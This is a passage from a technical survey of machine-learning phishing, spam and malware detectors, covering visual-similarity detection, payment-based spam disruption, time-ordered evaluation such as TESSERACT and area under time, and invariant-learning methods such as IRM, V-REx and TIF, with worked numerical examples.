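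*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning on 451,514 real phishing pages collected over two years. PhishIntention caught 66% of the pages that imitated brands on its reference list and 53% of all the phishing pages, and it flagged none of 2,500 harmless pages. Phishpedia, a similar detector that does not require a request for credentials, caught 88% and 70% but flagged 16% of the harmless pages. As with PiMRef, a second condition removed false alarms, but here it also removed far more correct detections.

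The main problem is that many phishing pages don't ask for credentials where the detector looks. Ji and colleagues sampled one page from each group of near-identical pages, and 2,155 of the 4,190 sampled pages had no such request. An attacker can direct the victim to a QR code instead, or perhaps put the login form on a later page. The attack still has to collect the password, but it doesn't have to do so on the page in the screenshot.

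Two further results point to the credentials check. Adding recent logos to the reference list raised Phishpedia's detection rate on known brands from 74% to 88%, but PhishIntention's only from 65.6% to 66.2%. Ji and colleagues also examined 1,000 pages that PhishIntention missed. In 377 of them, it located the right part of the page and the logo looked like the brand's. All but 28 of these failed another check, either for credentials or for the logo's proportions.

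The logo check also has weaknesses. About 15% of the 1,000 missed pages showed a version of the logo that was not on the reference list, and 4% had no logo. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues paired the genuine pages of 110 brands with lookalike domains. PhishIntention flagged 24% of these pairs when the logo was intact and under 1% after the researchers erased it. Phishpedia's rate fell from 68% to 11%.

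These figures do not establish that attackers can remove the logo without losing victims, because Ji and colleagues did not test whether visitors would still type their passwords into a page without one. If most visitors would leave, erasing the logo means fewer stolen passwords, and the logo remains a useful feature. But visitors may barely notice a missing logo on a page that otherwise looks right, in which case the logo is a surface cue.

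### The payment bottleneck in spam

A spammer who sells counterfeit medicine can change the email, the website and the domain, but still has to get paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed this business from the email to the delivery of the goods. They analysed three months of spam, mapped the domains and servers behind it, and made more than a hundred purchases from the advertised shops. The card payments showed which banks handled the merchants' money. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software in the study.

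The bank is a better target than the domain because it is much harder to replace. A new domain costs a few dollars and takes minutes to set up. A new merchant account requires paperwork, fees, waiting time and a bank willing to take on a risky customer. Language models have made the advertisements cheaper to write, but they don't make a bank more willing to process the payments.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examines what happened when brand owners and card networks put pressure on these accounts. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product, identify the bank from the payment and complain through the card network. The bank could then close the account. Merchants responded by looking for other banks and screening customers more strictly to block investigators' test orders, and some sales programmes closed.

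The screening made the bank harder for investigators to identify, but the shop still needed one. A shop that questions its customers or turns away suspicious orders also loses some real sales. In the formula for the attacker's best reply, screening therefore raises the chance of evasion but lowers the payoff.

For a mail filter, however, the payment trace is almost useless, because the bank's name does not appear in the email and a test purchase takes far longer than the time a filter has to decide. The trace also depends on how the victim pays, so it helps against shops that take cards but not against a scammer who asks for gift cards or cryptocurrency.

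### What the attacker controls

The four cases differ most in how much of the evidence the attacker can write or rearrange.

| Case | What the attacker controls | What the attacker does not control | A way around the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF | The entire file | How PDF readers run it | Spell the script's name so that the feature extractor misses it |
| PiMRef | The wording, the claimed identity and the choice of sending domain | Which domains the real organisation owns | Claim no clear identity, or hijack a real account |
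| PhishIntention | The page, its logo and its address | Which domains the real brand owns | Remove the logo or move the login form |
| Spam payments | The shop, and which customers it accepts | Whether a bank will process the payments | Find another bank, or turn away test buyers |

Facts held outside a message are harder to forge than claims made inside it. A phisher can write "This is PayPal" and use a language model to make the claim more convincing, but cannot make PayPal the owner of the phisher's domain.

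An outside fact helps detection only if the attack has to make a claim that contradicts it. PiMRef and PhishIntention both work well against an attacker who names a known organisation, but poorly against one who doesn't. Neither evaluation measured how many victims an attacker would lose by leaving the name out. An attacker using a hijacked account avoids the contradiction without losing any victims, and can also imitate the owner's normal behaviour. However, getting hold of such an account takes more work than rewriting an email.

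Defenders also have to keep their reference data accurate. PhishIntention flagged a genuine Santander website as phishing because its reference list included some of the bank's domains but not that one. Ji and colleagues warn that a detector could also make the opposite error. If it compares only the main part of a web address, it could accept capitalone.aaa as belonging to Capital One, whose real site is capitalone.com.

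An attacker might also exploit PiMRef's automatic search by inventing a conference, building it a convincing website and listing a working email address there. If the search program accepted the site as official, it would add the attacker's domain to the knowledge base, and the emails would pass the identity check. The attacker would lose the trust that comes with a famous name, but an invitation to an unfamiliar conference may not need it.

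## Testing a detector on later attacks

A defender who chooses features because an attack needs them is predicting that the detector will keep working on future attacks. The defender can test this prediction on past data by training the detector on data up to some date, freezing it, and scoring it separately on each later month.

Many published results come instead from k-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the collection, split it into, say, ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. This works well for data that don't change, but with attacks it means a detector can be trained on examples from 2016 and tested on examples from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so after shuffling, the training data usually contain a relative of each test item, whereas in real use some families are new.

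### How shuffling inflates the score

The usual score in these studies is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 malicious apps and 900 harmless ones appear in a month, and the detector flags 80 of the malicious apps and 20 of the harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 0.8, so F1 is 0.8 too.

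In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much the choice of test data matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid models how an app's functions call one another.

| Test arrangement | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data from all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
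| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last arrangement resembles real use. Pendlebury and colleagues turn the lesson into three rules:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, attacks and harmless items must come from the same dates. Otherwise, the detector may learn to tell old software from new software, for instance by the Android functions that an app uses.
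3. The test data must contain a realistic proportion of attacks.

Breaking the third rule can hide decay completely. If the example month had 900 malicious apps and 100 harmless ones, the same detector would flag 720 of the malicious apps and about 2 of the harmless ones. Its F1 would rise to 0.89 even though the detector had not improved, and a program that flagged everything would score 0.95. In *TESSERACT*, a version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.96 when 90% of the later test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were.

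The right proportion of malicious samples depends on the setting. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) warn against treating 10% as a universal figure in an extended version of *TESSERACT*. Most Android apps are harmless, whereas most web addresses used for software downloads are malicious.

When a language model extracts the intent-level features, the test emails should be newer than both the language model and the detector's training set. A language model released in 2025 may have trained on a public archive of phishing emails from 2022, or on articles describing those scams.

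Following the three rules doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of Android apps that both follow the rules and cover 2014 to 2018. All five detectors they tried scored higher on the same collection. That collection counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while the other required only 4. The higher threshold may have removed the less obvious malware. The collections also dated apps differently. The date stored in an app's code is easy to fake, and old malware often resurfaces years later. Chow and colleagues add that a result from a single cut-off date may be due to luck, so it is worth repeating a test with several dates.

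### Area under time

To compare detectors over a whole test, Pendlebury and colleagues define the area under time, or AUT. If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are a detector's scores in N successive periods, then

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1).

For F1 scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.925, 0.85 and 0.75. The AUT is the mean of these three averages, 0.842. The ordinary mean of the four scores is slightly lower, at 0.8375, because AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

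A high starting score raises AUT, as does slow decay. A detector that scores 0.80 in all four periods can therefore have a lower AUT than one that starts higher but falls below 0.80 by the last period. Tests of whether intent-level features last longer should also include a plot of the score in each period.

Each period also needs enough data. Pendlebury and colleagues aim for at least 1,000 apps, about 100 of which are malicious if malware makes up 10%. If only 1% of emails are phishing, 1,000 emails contain about ten attacks, and a single miss lowers recall by about ten percentage points.

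Over the 24 test months, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. DREBIN beat the network for the first few months and then fell behind. Since both used the same features, the difference must have come from the learning method. A comparison of intent-level and pattern-level features should therefore use the same learning method for both, or an effect of the learning method may be mistaken for an effect of the features.

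MaMaDroid's results suggest that abstract features do not always last. Its features describe how an app's functions call each other, which seems closer to what the app does than DREBIN's list of components, yet MaMaDroid's performance decayed fastest. Pendlebury and colleagues suspect that it learned relations that soon became obsolete. It also used a different learning method from DREBIN's, so the features may not be the only reason.

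A detector can also drift in ways that a summary score misses. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which a Windows malware detector was trained on three months of data and then ran unchanged. The summary score, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, never fell below 99.86%. But the threshold, set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, flagged 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

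### Rejecting samples that no longer fit

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes Transcendent, a system that rejects a detector's verdicts on unfamiliar apps as attacks drift away from the training data. Suppose DREBIN labels a new app harmless. Transcendent measures the app's distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious apps and compares it with the distances of known harmless apps. If 4 of 200 known harmless apps are at least as close to the boundary, the new app's p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. When the p-value is below the threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the verdict and sets the app aside for an analyst or further checks. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds on data from the training period to maximize F1 among the accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of the apps.

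Barbero and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018. When they counted all its verdicts, its AUT was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how they divided the training data. When they counted only the verdicts that Transcendent accepted, AUT was between 0.76 and 0.95. But the accepted verdicts exclude many of the hard cases. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical company can label 80 a day by hand.

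Rejecting verdicts based on the detector's own probabilities worked much worse, with an AUT between 0.39 and 0.53. So a detector's probabilities are a poor indicator of whether it is out of date.

The share of harmless apps that Transcendent rejected stayed fairly stable, while the share of malware it rejected changed with the detector's performance. Barbero and colleagues conclude from this that changes in malware cause most of the decay.

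Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion more directly in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*. They tracked the average score that DREBIN's model gave to each class. The average for harmless apps stayed almost the same, but the average for malware fell and was on the harmless side of the boundary after ten months. However, both studies used the same type of detector and took their apps from the same archive, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

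Angioni and colleagues also worked out which features were responsible. If w_j is feature j's weight in the model and m_j is the monthly change in the share of malware with that feature, the feature's contribution to the change in malware's average score is

δ_j = w_j × m_j.

For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and the share of malware containing it falls by 3 percentage points a month, δ_j is 2 × (−0.03), or −0.06 a month. Detection can also weaken when more malware includes a feature that the model associates with harmless apps.

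Roughly 100 features out of 465,608 caused most of the decay. Many of the harmless-looking features that malware had begun to include were commonly used web addresses. This is modest support for the view that surface features go first, and it fits earlier research described in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), which found that shifts in existing features outweigh the arrival of new ones. The same calculation could compare intent-level and pattern-level features within one detector. It would still not predict performance exactly. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) finds that detectors with more stable features generally perform better, but the match is not one-to-one. (Angioni and colleagues went on to train a version that relies less on the unstable features.)

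### Drift in spam and phishing

Fawcett gave an early account of drift in email. He searched an archive of one person's spam from 2002 for words that were unusually common in a given week. Terms such as "free" and "click" recurred throughout the year, "christmas" surged at the end, and "lagos" and "beneficiary" came in a burst with the Nigerian money scam. In April 2003, a wave of spam advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The wave soon passed, and few of its words kept any predictive power.

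In a test that covers only a few months, a seasonal change or a fad can thus look like lasting decay. Fawcett also noted that some kinds of spam, such as mortgage refinancing offers, never went away, although even their vocabulary changed. This is consistent with the case for intent-level features, but Fawcett did not test a detector based on them.

Fernando and Komninos tested phishing detection on links collected between 2016 and 2024. They described each link with 75 features, such as its characters, domain and redirections, and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

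| Test data | Trained on 2016: detection rate | Trained on 2016: false positive rate | Trained on the same year: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% | 86.3% |
| 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% | 83.1% |
| 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% | 78.4% |
| 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% | Not reported |

The figures for training on the same year come from cross-validation. Time may not be the only reason the detector lost so much accuracy. The four sets of links came from different collections, and detection was better in 2021 than in 2019, though with more false positives. Even detectors trained and tested on links from the same year were worse at catching phishing in 2021 than in 2016.

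False positives also rose, so the harmless links must have changed too, either over time or because of which collection was used. In Android malware, nearly all the change is on the malicious side, but this may not be true of phishing. Training on more recent data raised the detection rate on links from 2024, from 56.9% with 2016 data to 68.1% with 2019 data and 68.9% with 2021 data.

### AURA's eleven years of phishing

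Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) tested a detector called AURA over a longer period, using 3,000 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, grouped by year from 2015 to 2025. AURA first scores the links in an email. If that score is uncertain, or the email has no links, a small language model called DistilBERT analyzes the text. F1 peaked at 0.9793 in 2017 and fell to its lowest value, 0.9245, in 2025.

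The decline is larger than it looks, because recall fell from 99.3% to 91.3% over the same eight years. AURA missed fewer than one phishing email in a hundred in 2017 and about nine in a hundred in 2025. With an average of about 270 phishing emails a year, that drop is too large to be chance, though the smaller changes between neighbouring years may be.

Berjawi and colleagues link the recent decline to legitimate-looking domains and to messages written with language models. Both causes are plausible, but the researchers did not separate machine-written emails from the rest. F1 had already fallen to 0.9532 by 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In a second collection, made up of general spam, the worst year was 2019.

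The yearly scores also break all three of TESSERACT's rules:

- Some of the links used for training date from late 2024 and 2025, and the training emails include synthetic ones that Toth and colleagues produced from real phishing.
- All the harmless test emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so AURA may have been separating old office mail from modern mail.
- Half of the test emails were phishing, which is far more than most inboxes receive.

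In AURA's favour, its text model was tested on real phishing emails several years newer than the real emails in its training data. Those real emails all came from collections released by 2010.

AURA may not be good evidence for intent-level features, because it isn't clear that it uses them. Its link features are the address's length, the number of hyphens and other symbols, whether the address begins with "https", and a numerical summary of the whole address. These are mostly pattern-level. AURA has no plausibility feature that checks whether the sender owns the domain.

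Most of the performance comes from the text. DistilBERT alone had an F1 of 0.918 on the Nazario emails, compared with 0.459 for the links alone and 0.950 for the full system. Berjawi and colleagues describe the text analysis as semantic, but DistilBERT learned from emails labelled only as spam or legitimate. It may have learned to recognise a request for a password, or just the phrases that usually surround one. The fairly slow decline in its performance fits either explanation.

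### What past attackers had no reason to change

None of these studies compared an intent-level detector with a pattern-level detector in the same time-ordered test. In such a test, a rapid decline in the intent-level detector's performance would show that its features were not invariant in practice, but a slow decline would be harder to interpret because it could have several explanations.

The main problem with testing a detector on later attacks is that most attackers in an archive were trying to get past the filters of their own time, not the detector under test. If those filters mostly looked at wording, attackers had a reason to change the wording but not the request for a password, so the request would look stable for years. Once many mail providers flag that request, attackers have a reason to change it too.

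Archives also leave out attacks that nobody recognised. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13% of the source archive. A new kind of attack that evaded nearly every engine would be missing from the test or labelled "harmless".

The two kinds of test can differ greatly for malicious PDFs. Barbero and colleagues also ran Transcendent with a classifier built on the features of Hidost, one of the PDF detectors in the previous section. They describe the PDF data as relatively stable over time, though the data cover only five weeks in 2012. Yet in the tests by Tong and colleagues, the adaptive attack EvadeML got 98 of 100 malicious files past Hidost.

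## Training a detector to ignore what changes

The dates of past attacks are useful for training a detector as well as for testing it. If a feature's link to attacks weakened between January and June, it may weaken again, so the detector should rely on it less. Invariant learning applies this idea by dividing the training data into environments, subsets collected under different conditions, such as in different months. It then looks for relations between features and labels that hold in every environment.

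### Why ordinary training learns temporary cues

Researchers call ordinary training empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a detector f in environment e, where the loss measures how far a score is from the correct answer. With m environments of equal size, ERM chooses the f that minimises

R_1(f) + R_2(f) + … + R_m(f).

When training minimises only the total error across all months, a feature that works very well in one month and less well in the next can beat one that works moderately well in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels in deserts, so the model learns to recognise green landscapes and fails on a cow on a beach. Grass might appear behind 80% of the cows photographed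 in one country and 90% in another. That difference suggests that the background is unreliable, but it is lost when the photographs from both countries are shuffled together.

The same thing can happen with email. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all emails are attacks and that a detector takes two features as input. The surface cue, the word "urgent", appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless emails in the first month, so it agrees with the label 90% of the time. In the second month it agrees 80% of the time. The goal feature, a request for a password, agrees 75% of the time in both months. The two features occur independently of each other among attacks, and also among harmless emails.

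Over the two months, the cue matches the label 85% of the time and the goal feature 75%. A detector trained with ERM uses both, but follows the cue whenever they disagree. If attackers then drop the word and honest senders start using it, so that the cue matches the label only 10% of the time, the detector's accuracy falls to 10%. A detector that used only the goal feature would still be right 75% of the time.

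### The invariance condition and two penalties

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, is the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose. It splits the detector into a representation Φ, which turns an input X into a summary, and a classifier w, which turns the summary into a score. Let the label Y be +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless email, and let E_e be the average in environment e. The representation satisfies the invariance condition if, for every summary h,

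E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment e.

Under this condition, emails with the same summary are equally likely to be attacks whichever month they come from. The goal feature meets it, because 75% of the emails that ask for a password are attacks in both months. The cue does not, because the corresponding figures are 90% and 80%.

The condition also depends on how common attacks are. If attacks fell from half of all email to a tenth, only 25% of password requests would come from attackers, even if attackers and honest senders wrote exactly as before. A defender who uses months as environments should therefore first weight the data so that each month has the same share of attacks.

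IRM minimises the total loss on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment at once. This is hard to compute, since testing each candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem for every month. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the score directly and multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1. It minimises the sum, over all environments, of

R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1)².

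The derivative measures how the loss in month e would change if every score were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when the scores have the best scale for that month. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty called V-REx. It minimises

β × Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)) + R_1(f) + … + R_m(f),

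where Var is the variance of the losses, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, and β sets the penalty's weight. A detector that relies on the cue has a lower loss in months when the cue is strong. To make its losses equal, it has to give up the cue, even though its loss in the best month will rise.

### What each method learns from the two months

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) solves a problem with the same percentages, using the loss ½ × (score − Y)². The solutions are given below in terms of the email example, where a positive score means "attack".

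| The email contains | ERM's score | IRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both the cue and the goal feature | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Only the cue | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| Only the goal feature | −0.31 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −0.89 | −0.5 |

IRMv1 reaches the same scores as IRM here when λ is very large. ERM's scores are a compromise between the two months. Multiplying them all by 1.07 would reduce the loss in the first month, when the cue was more reliable, and multiplying them by 0.92 would reduce it in the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to this multiplier is therefore not zero in either month, so IRMv1 adds a penalty. No rescaling would improve the goal-only scores in either month, so IRMv1 adds no penalty for them.

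V-REx also selects the goal feature if β is large enough. The ERM detector's loss is 0.17 in the first month and 0.27 in the second, while the goal-only detector's is 0.375 in both. Given only these two detectors, V-REx selects the goal-only one once β exceeds about 120. If the cue then reverses, the ERM detector's loss rises to 0.985, while the goal-only detector's stays at 0.375. Giving every email a score of 0 would result in a loss of 0.5.

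Arjovsky and colleagues obtained a similar result with coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour served as the cue and shape as the goal feature. After the link between colour and label reversed, ERM was right 17% of the time and IRM 67%. V-REx reached 69%, and the best possible score without colour was 75%.

Suppose that in the third month attackers keep the cue unchanged but hide the goal feature in half the attacks that showed it, perhaps by asking for the password over the phone. The request now appears in 37.5% of attacks, down from 75%, and still appears in 25% of harmless emails. The goal-only detector correctly classifies 37.5% of the attacks and 75% of the harmless emails, so its accuracy falls from 75% to about 56%. Its loss rises to 0.56, which is worse than giving every email a score of 0. The ERM detector's verdicts follow the cue, so its accuracy does not change.

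Which detector is better depends on which feature the attackers change. They are more likely to change the cue because that is easier, but we infer this from how the attack works. The two months of data show only that the goal feature had not changed yet.

### TIF: months as environments for Android malware

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied invariant learning to Android malware in *TIF*. They used about 357,000 apps, training on those from 2014, with each month as an environment, and testing on those from 2015 to June 2025. TIF changes only how a detector learns, so it can be used with different feature sets. The detectors they tried included DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features.

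Training has two stages:

1. The network learns to separate malware from harmless apps within each month. It does so partly through contrastive learning, which pulls similar items together in the network's internal representation and pushes different ones apart. Because malware comes in many families, TIF gives each class several movable reference points, called proxies, and draws each app towards the ones it most resembles. Further terms keep the proxies within a class spread out and the centres of the two classes apart.
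2. The network continues learning from all the months together, with an added penalty called gradient alignment. This is the penalty from IRMv1, except that each month has its own scaling factor in place of the shared w.

The order matters because the penalty can only select among features the network has already learned. A randomly initialized network may have few useful ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy from Angioni and colleagues, who retrain DREBIN with the absolute weight |w_j| capped at a chosen limit r for the features that contributed most to its decay. The table gives the area under time (AUT), which summarizes F1 over successive periods, for four of the test years.

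| Test year | DREBIN | DREBIN with capped weights | DeepDrebin | DeepDrebin with TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.859 | 0.928 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.794 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.717 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.654 |

TIF helped most in the first few years. It raised DeepDrebin's AUT by 0.069 in 2015 but by only 0.038 in 2025. By 2021, capping the weights of a linear model did as well as TIF. The 2025 figures are uncertain because that year's test data contain only 116 malicious apps.

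These AUTs are not comparable with those in *TESSERACT*, partly because Zheng and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 for malware and the F1 for harmless apps. If 10% of apps are malicious, a detector that labels every app harmless still gets a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

Zheng and colleagues trained versions of DeepDrebin without some of TIF's parts, which shows how much of the improvement comes from learning invariance. For 2015, contrastive learning in both stages raised the AUT from 0.859 to 0.913, and gradient alignment, the invariance penalty, added another 0.015. Most of the first-year gain thus came from better representations, not the penalty. The penalty may matter more in later years, since for 2018 the full system reached 0.794, against 0.750 for contrastive learning alone. By 2021, however, the full system was slightly worse than contrastive learning alone, at 0.717 against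 0.720.

Monthly environments worked best for the first four test years, but quarterly ones did better from 2019 onwards, with an AUT of 0.750 in 2021 compared with 0.717 for monthly ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because quarters differ more from one another and give a fuller sample of each period.

TIF also reduced the need for updates. In a simulation covering 2015 to 2021, the researchers updated a detector whenever its F1 on the next month's apps fell below 0.90, each time adding 100 apps with uncertain predictions. HCC, a method for continual updating, needed 65 updates without TIF and 38 with it. This saves analysts a useful amount of time, although 38 updates in seven years is still about one every two months. The trigger was also idealised, since a real defender doesn't know a detector's F1 until someone has labelled the new apps.

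### Did TIF learn intent?

Zheng and colleagues argue that malware keeps its purpose while its code changes, and that TIF detects what they call "intent-level behavioral prerequisites". Their examples are Airpush and Hiddad, two adware families that show unwanted advertisements to the phone's owner. Such an app needs to detect when the owner is active and whether the phone is online. TIF gives high importance to the signals that someone has unlocked the phone and that a new app has been installed, and to permission to check the network. Ordinary DeepDrebin gives more importance to particular ways of doing these things, such as a function that lists the running apps.

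The full rankings are less clear-cut. For the Airpush apps in the training data, TIF's four most important features are all web addresses, including the Google Play store and two addresses of RevMob, an advertising network. An attacker could switch advertising networks without changing the app's purpose. For Hiddad, which was absent from the training data, ordinary DeepDrebin also ranks the unlocking signal and the new-app signal second and third. Many harmless apps also check the network, so the permission to do so is weak evidence of intent by itself.

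A second measure is similarly ambiguous. For each feature, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the difference between its frequency in malware and in harmless apps by its importance to the model, then added up the results. A high total means the model relies on features that still separate the two classes. TIF's total was higher than DeepDrebin's throughout the test, which they take as a sign that its features last longer. But for malware families present in training, TIF's total fell 61%, from 32.2 to 12.5, while DeepDrebin's fell 56%, from 27.2 to 12.0. TIF started with better features and kept a small lead, but its features did not decay proportionally more slowly.

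The evidence that TIF defends against ordinary drift is therefore good, at least for the first few years, but only a few examples support the claim that it detects intent. Zheng and colleagues also leave adaptive attacks out of scope.

### Why invariant training often fails to beat ordinary training

Even without an attacker, the penalties can fail to produce an invariant model. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the cue agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. Although the stable feature is the stronger one here, IRMv1 with a very large λ relies on the cue more than ERM does. If the cue's agreement then drops to 10%, the loss is 0.18 for true IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for this version of IRMv1. The penalty checks only whether rescaling the scores would reduce the loss, and some mixtures of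 the two features pass that check in every environment without being invariant. Adding more environments in which the cue is about as reliable doesn't solve the problem.

Small samples cause a different failure. A feature that is right 75% of the time might be right in 74.5% or 75.5% of the emails collected in a given month. When Kamath and colleagues added differences of about this size to three environments, the strictest form of the penalty produced a model that ignored both features and gave every input a score of 0. So λ has to be large enough to remove the cue but small enough to keep the useful feature despite chance variation.

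Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their linear model, some features keep the same relation to the label while d others change from one environment to the next. IRM finds the ideal detector if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, it relies on changing features, even with unlimited data from each environment. A detector that uses only the changing features can then have a lower training loss than the ideal one.

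Angioni and colleagues traced most of DREBIN's decay to roughly 100 features, far more than the twelve months in a year of data. This suggests that a year of monthly data may be too little to expose every unstable feature. The comparison is only a rough warning, because Android apps do not follow the model's assumptions, such as normally distributed features.

Their result for non-linear detectors is more discouraging. They prove that a detector can nearly minimise the IRM penalty and behave almost ideally on the training data, yet classify nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment the same way as an ERM-trained detector. Training may not find such a detector, but a low penalty on past data doesn't rule out that it has.

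Choosing λ is difficult because a defender can't test on future attacks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made this problem central to its comparison of methods. Testing on held-out emails from the training months would favour the wrong detector in the example above, since the cue is right 85% of the time in those months and the goal feature only 75%. Holding out one whole month at a time is closer to the real task, but it still assumes that future months will resemble past ones. IRM's good results on coloured digits depended on settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had selected partly by looking at the test data, and the V-REx experiment reused those settings.

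Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven collections of images. When they tuned every method with equal care, ERM did as well as or better than the others. The paper on V-REx reports a similar result for its own method on four of these collections. A later paper, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), tested the methods on the coloured digits. After the colour reversed, ERM scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and V-REx 20.3%, whereas the original experiments reported 67% for IRM and 69% for V-REx. The later paper's own method did much better than all three, at 59.9%.

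More recent work has not overturned the general finding. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) attributes it to theories that assume many diverse environments, while real datasets have few, but notes that methods combining several models have done much better than ERM. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) improved on the best earlier results by 0.7 percentage points on one image benchmark and 1.8 on another. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites the strength of well-tuned ERM as its reason for re-examining newer methods.

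All these comparisons use images or similar data. Invariant training may help more with malware, because malware changes steadily and its samples are dated. TIF did beat ERM in every test year. A defender who wants to try such a method should still compare it with a carefully tuned ordinary detector and with a simple alternative, such as capping the weights of unstable features.

### Detectors that ignore too much

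A detector can also be too stable. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor that uses no features is invariant but useless. IRM's loss term is supposed to prevent this. V-REx has a related weakness. If some months are harder than others, for instance because their labels contain more mistakes, it can make the losses equal by getting worse in the easy months.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found that they could change the part of an image that determines its correct label without changing the network's internal response. A year later, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that some defences make this problem worse. When they made small changes that altered what people saw in an image, models hardened to ignore changes of that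 size kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

Defenders can easily make the same mistake with phishing. Suppose a defender takes known attacks, swaps in different company names and sending domains, and trains the detector to give every version the same score. The detector learns to ignore both. If an attacker then copies a genuine PayPal notice word for word and sends it from a domain that PayPal doesn't own, the detector can't tell the copy from the real notice, because the domain is the only difference. Before training a detector to ignore a change, the defender has to check that the change can never turn a harmless email into an attack.

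### A month that is missing from the training data

Every method in this section assumes something about how future environments relate to past ones. V-REx assumes that future changes go in similar directions to past ones, though they may be larger. In the example, the cue's agreement fell from 90% to 80% during training, so V-REx can prepare the detector for a fall to 10%. But there was no sign in those two months that the password request might disappear.

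IRM's guarantees apply to environments where the average label, given its direct causes, stays the same. A password request is a consequence of an attack, not a cause of it, and the attacker decides whether to include one. In both training months, attacks made up 75% of emails with a request and 25% of emails without one. When attackers hid half the requests, those shares changed to 60% and 45%.

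Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which invariance carries over to unseen environments. If all environments follow a single, very smooth mathematical rule, two training environments are almost always enough to identify the invariant detectors. If the rule is merely continuous, a relation can hold in infinitely many training environments and still fail outside them. Seasonal changes in email might roughly follow a smooth rule, but an attacker who notices that a detector looks for password requests has a strong reason to break that rule.

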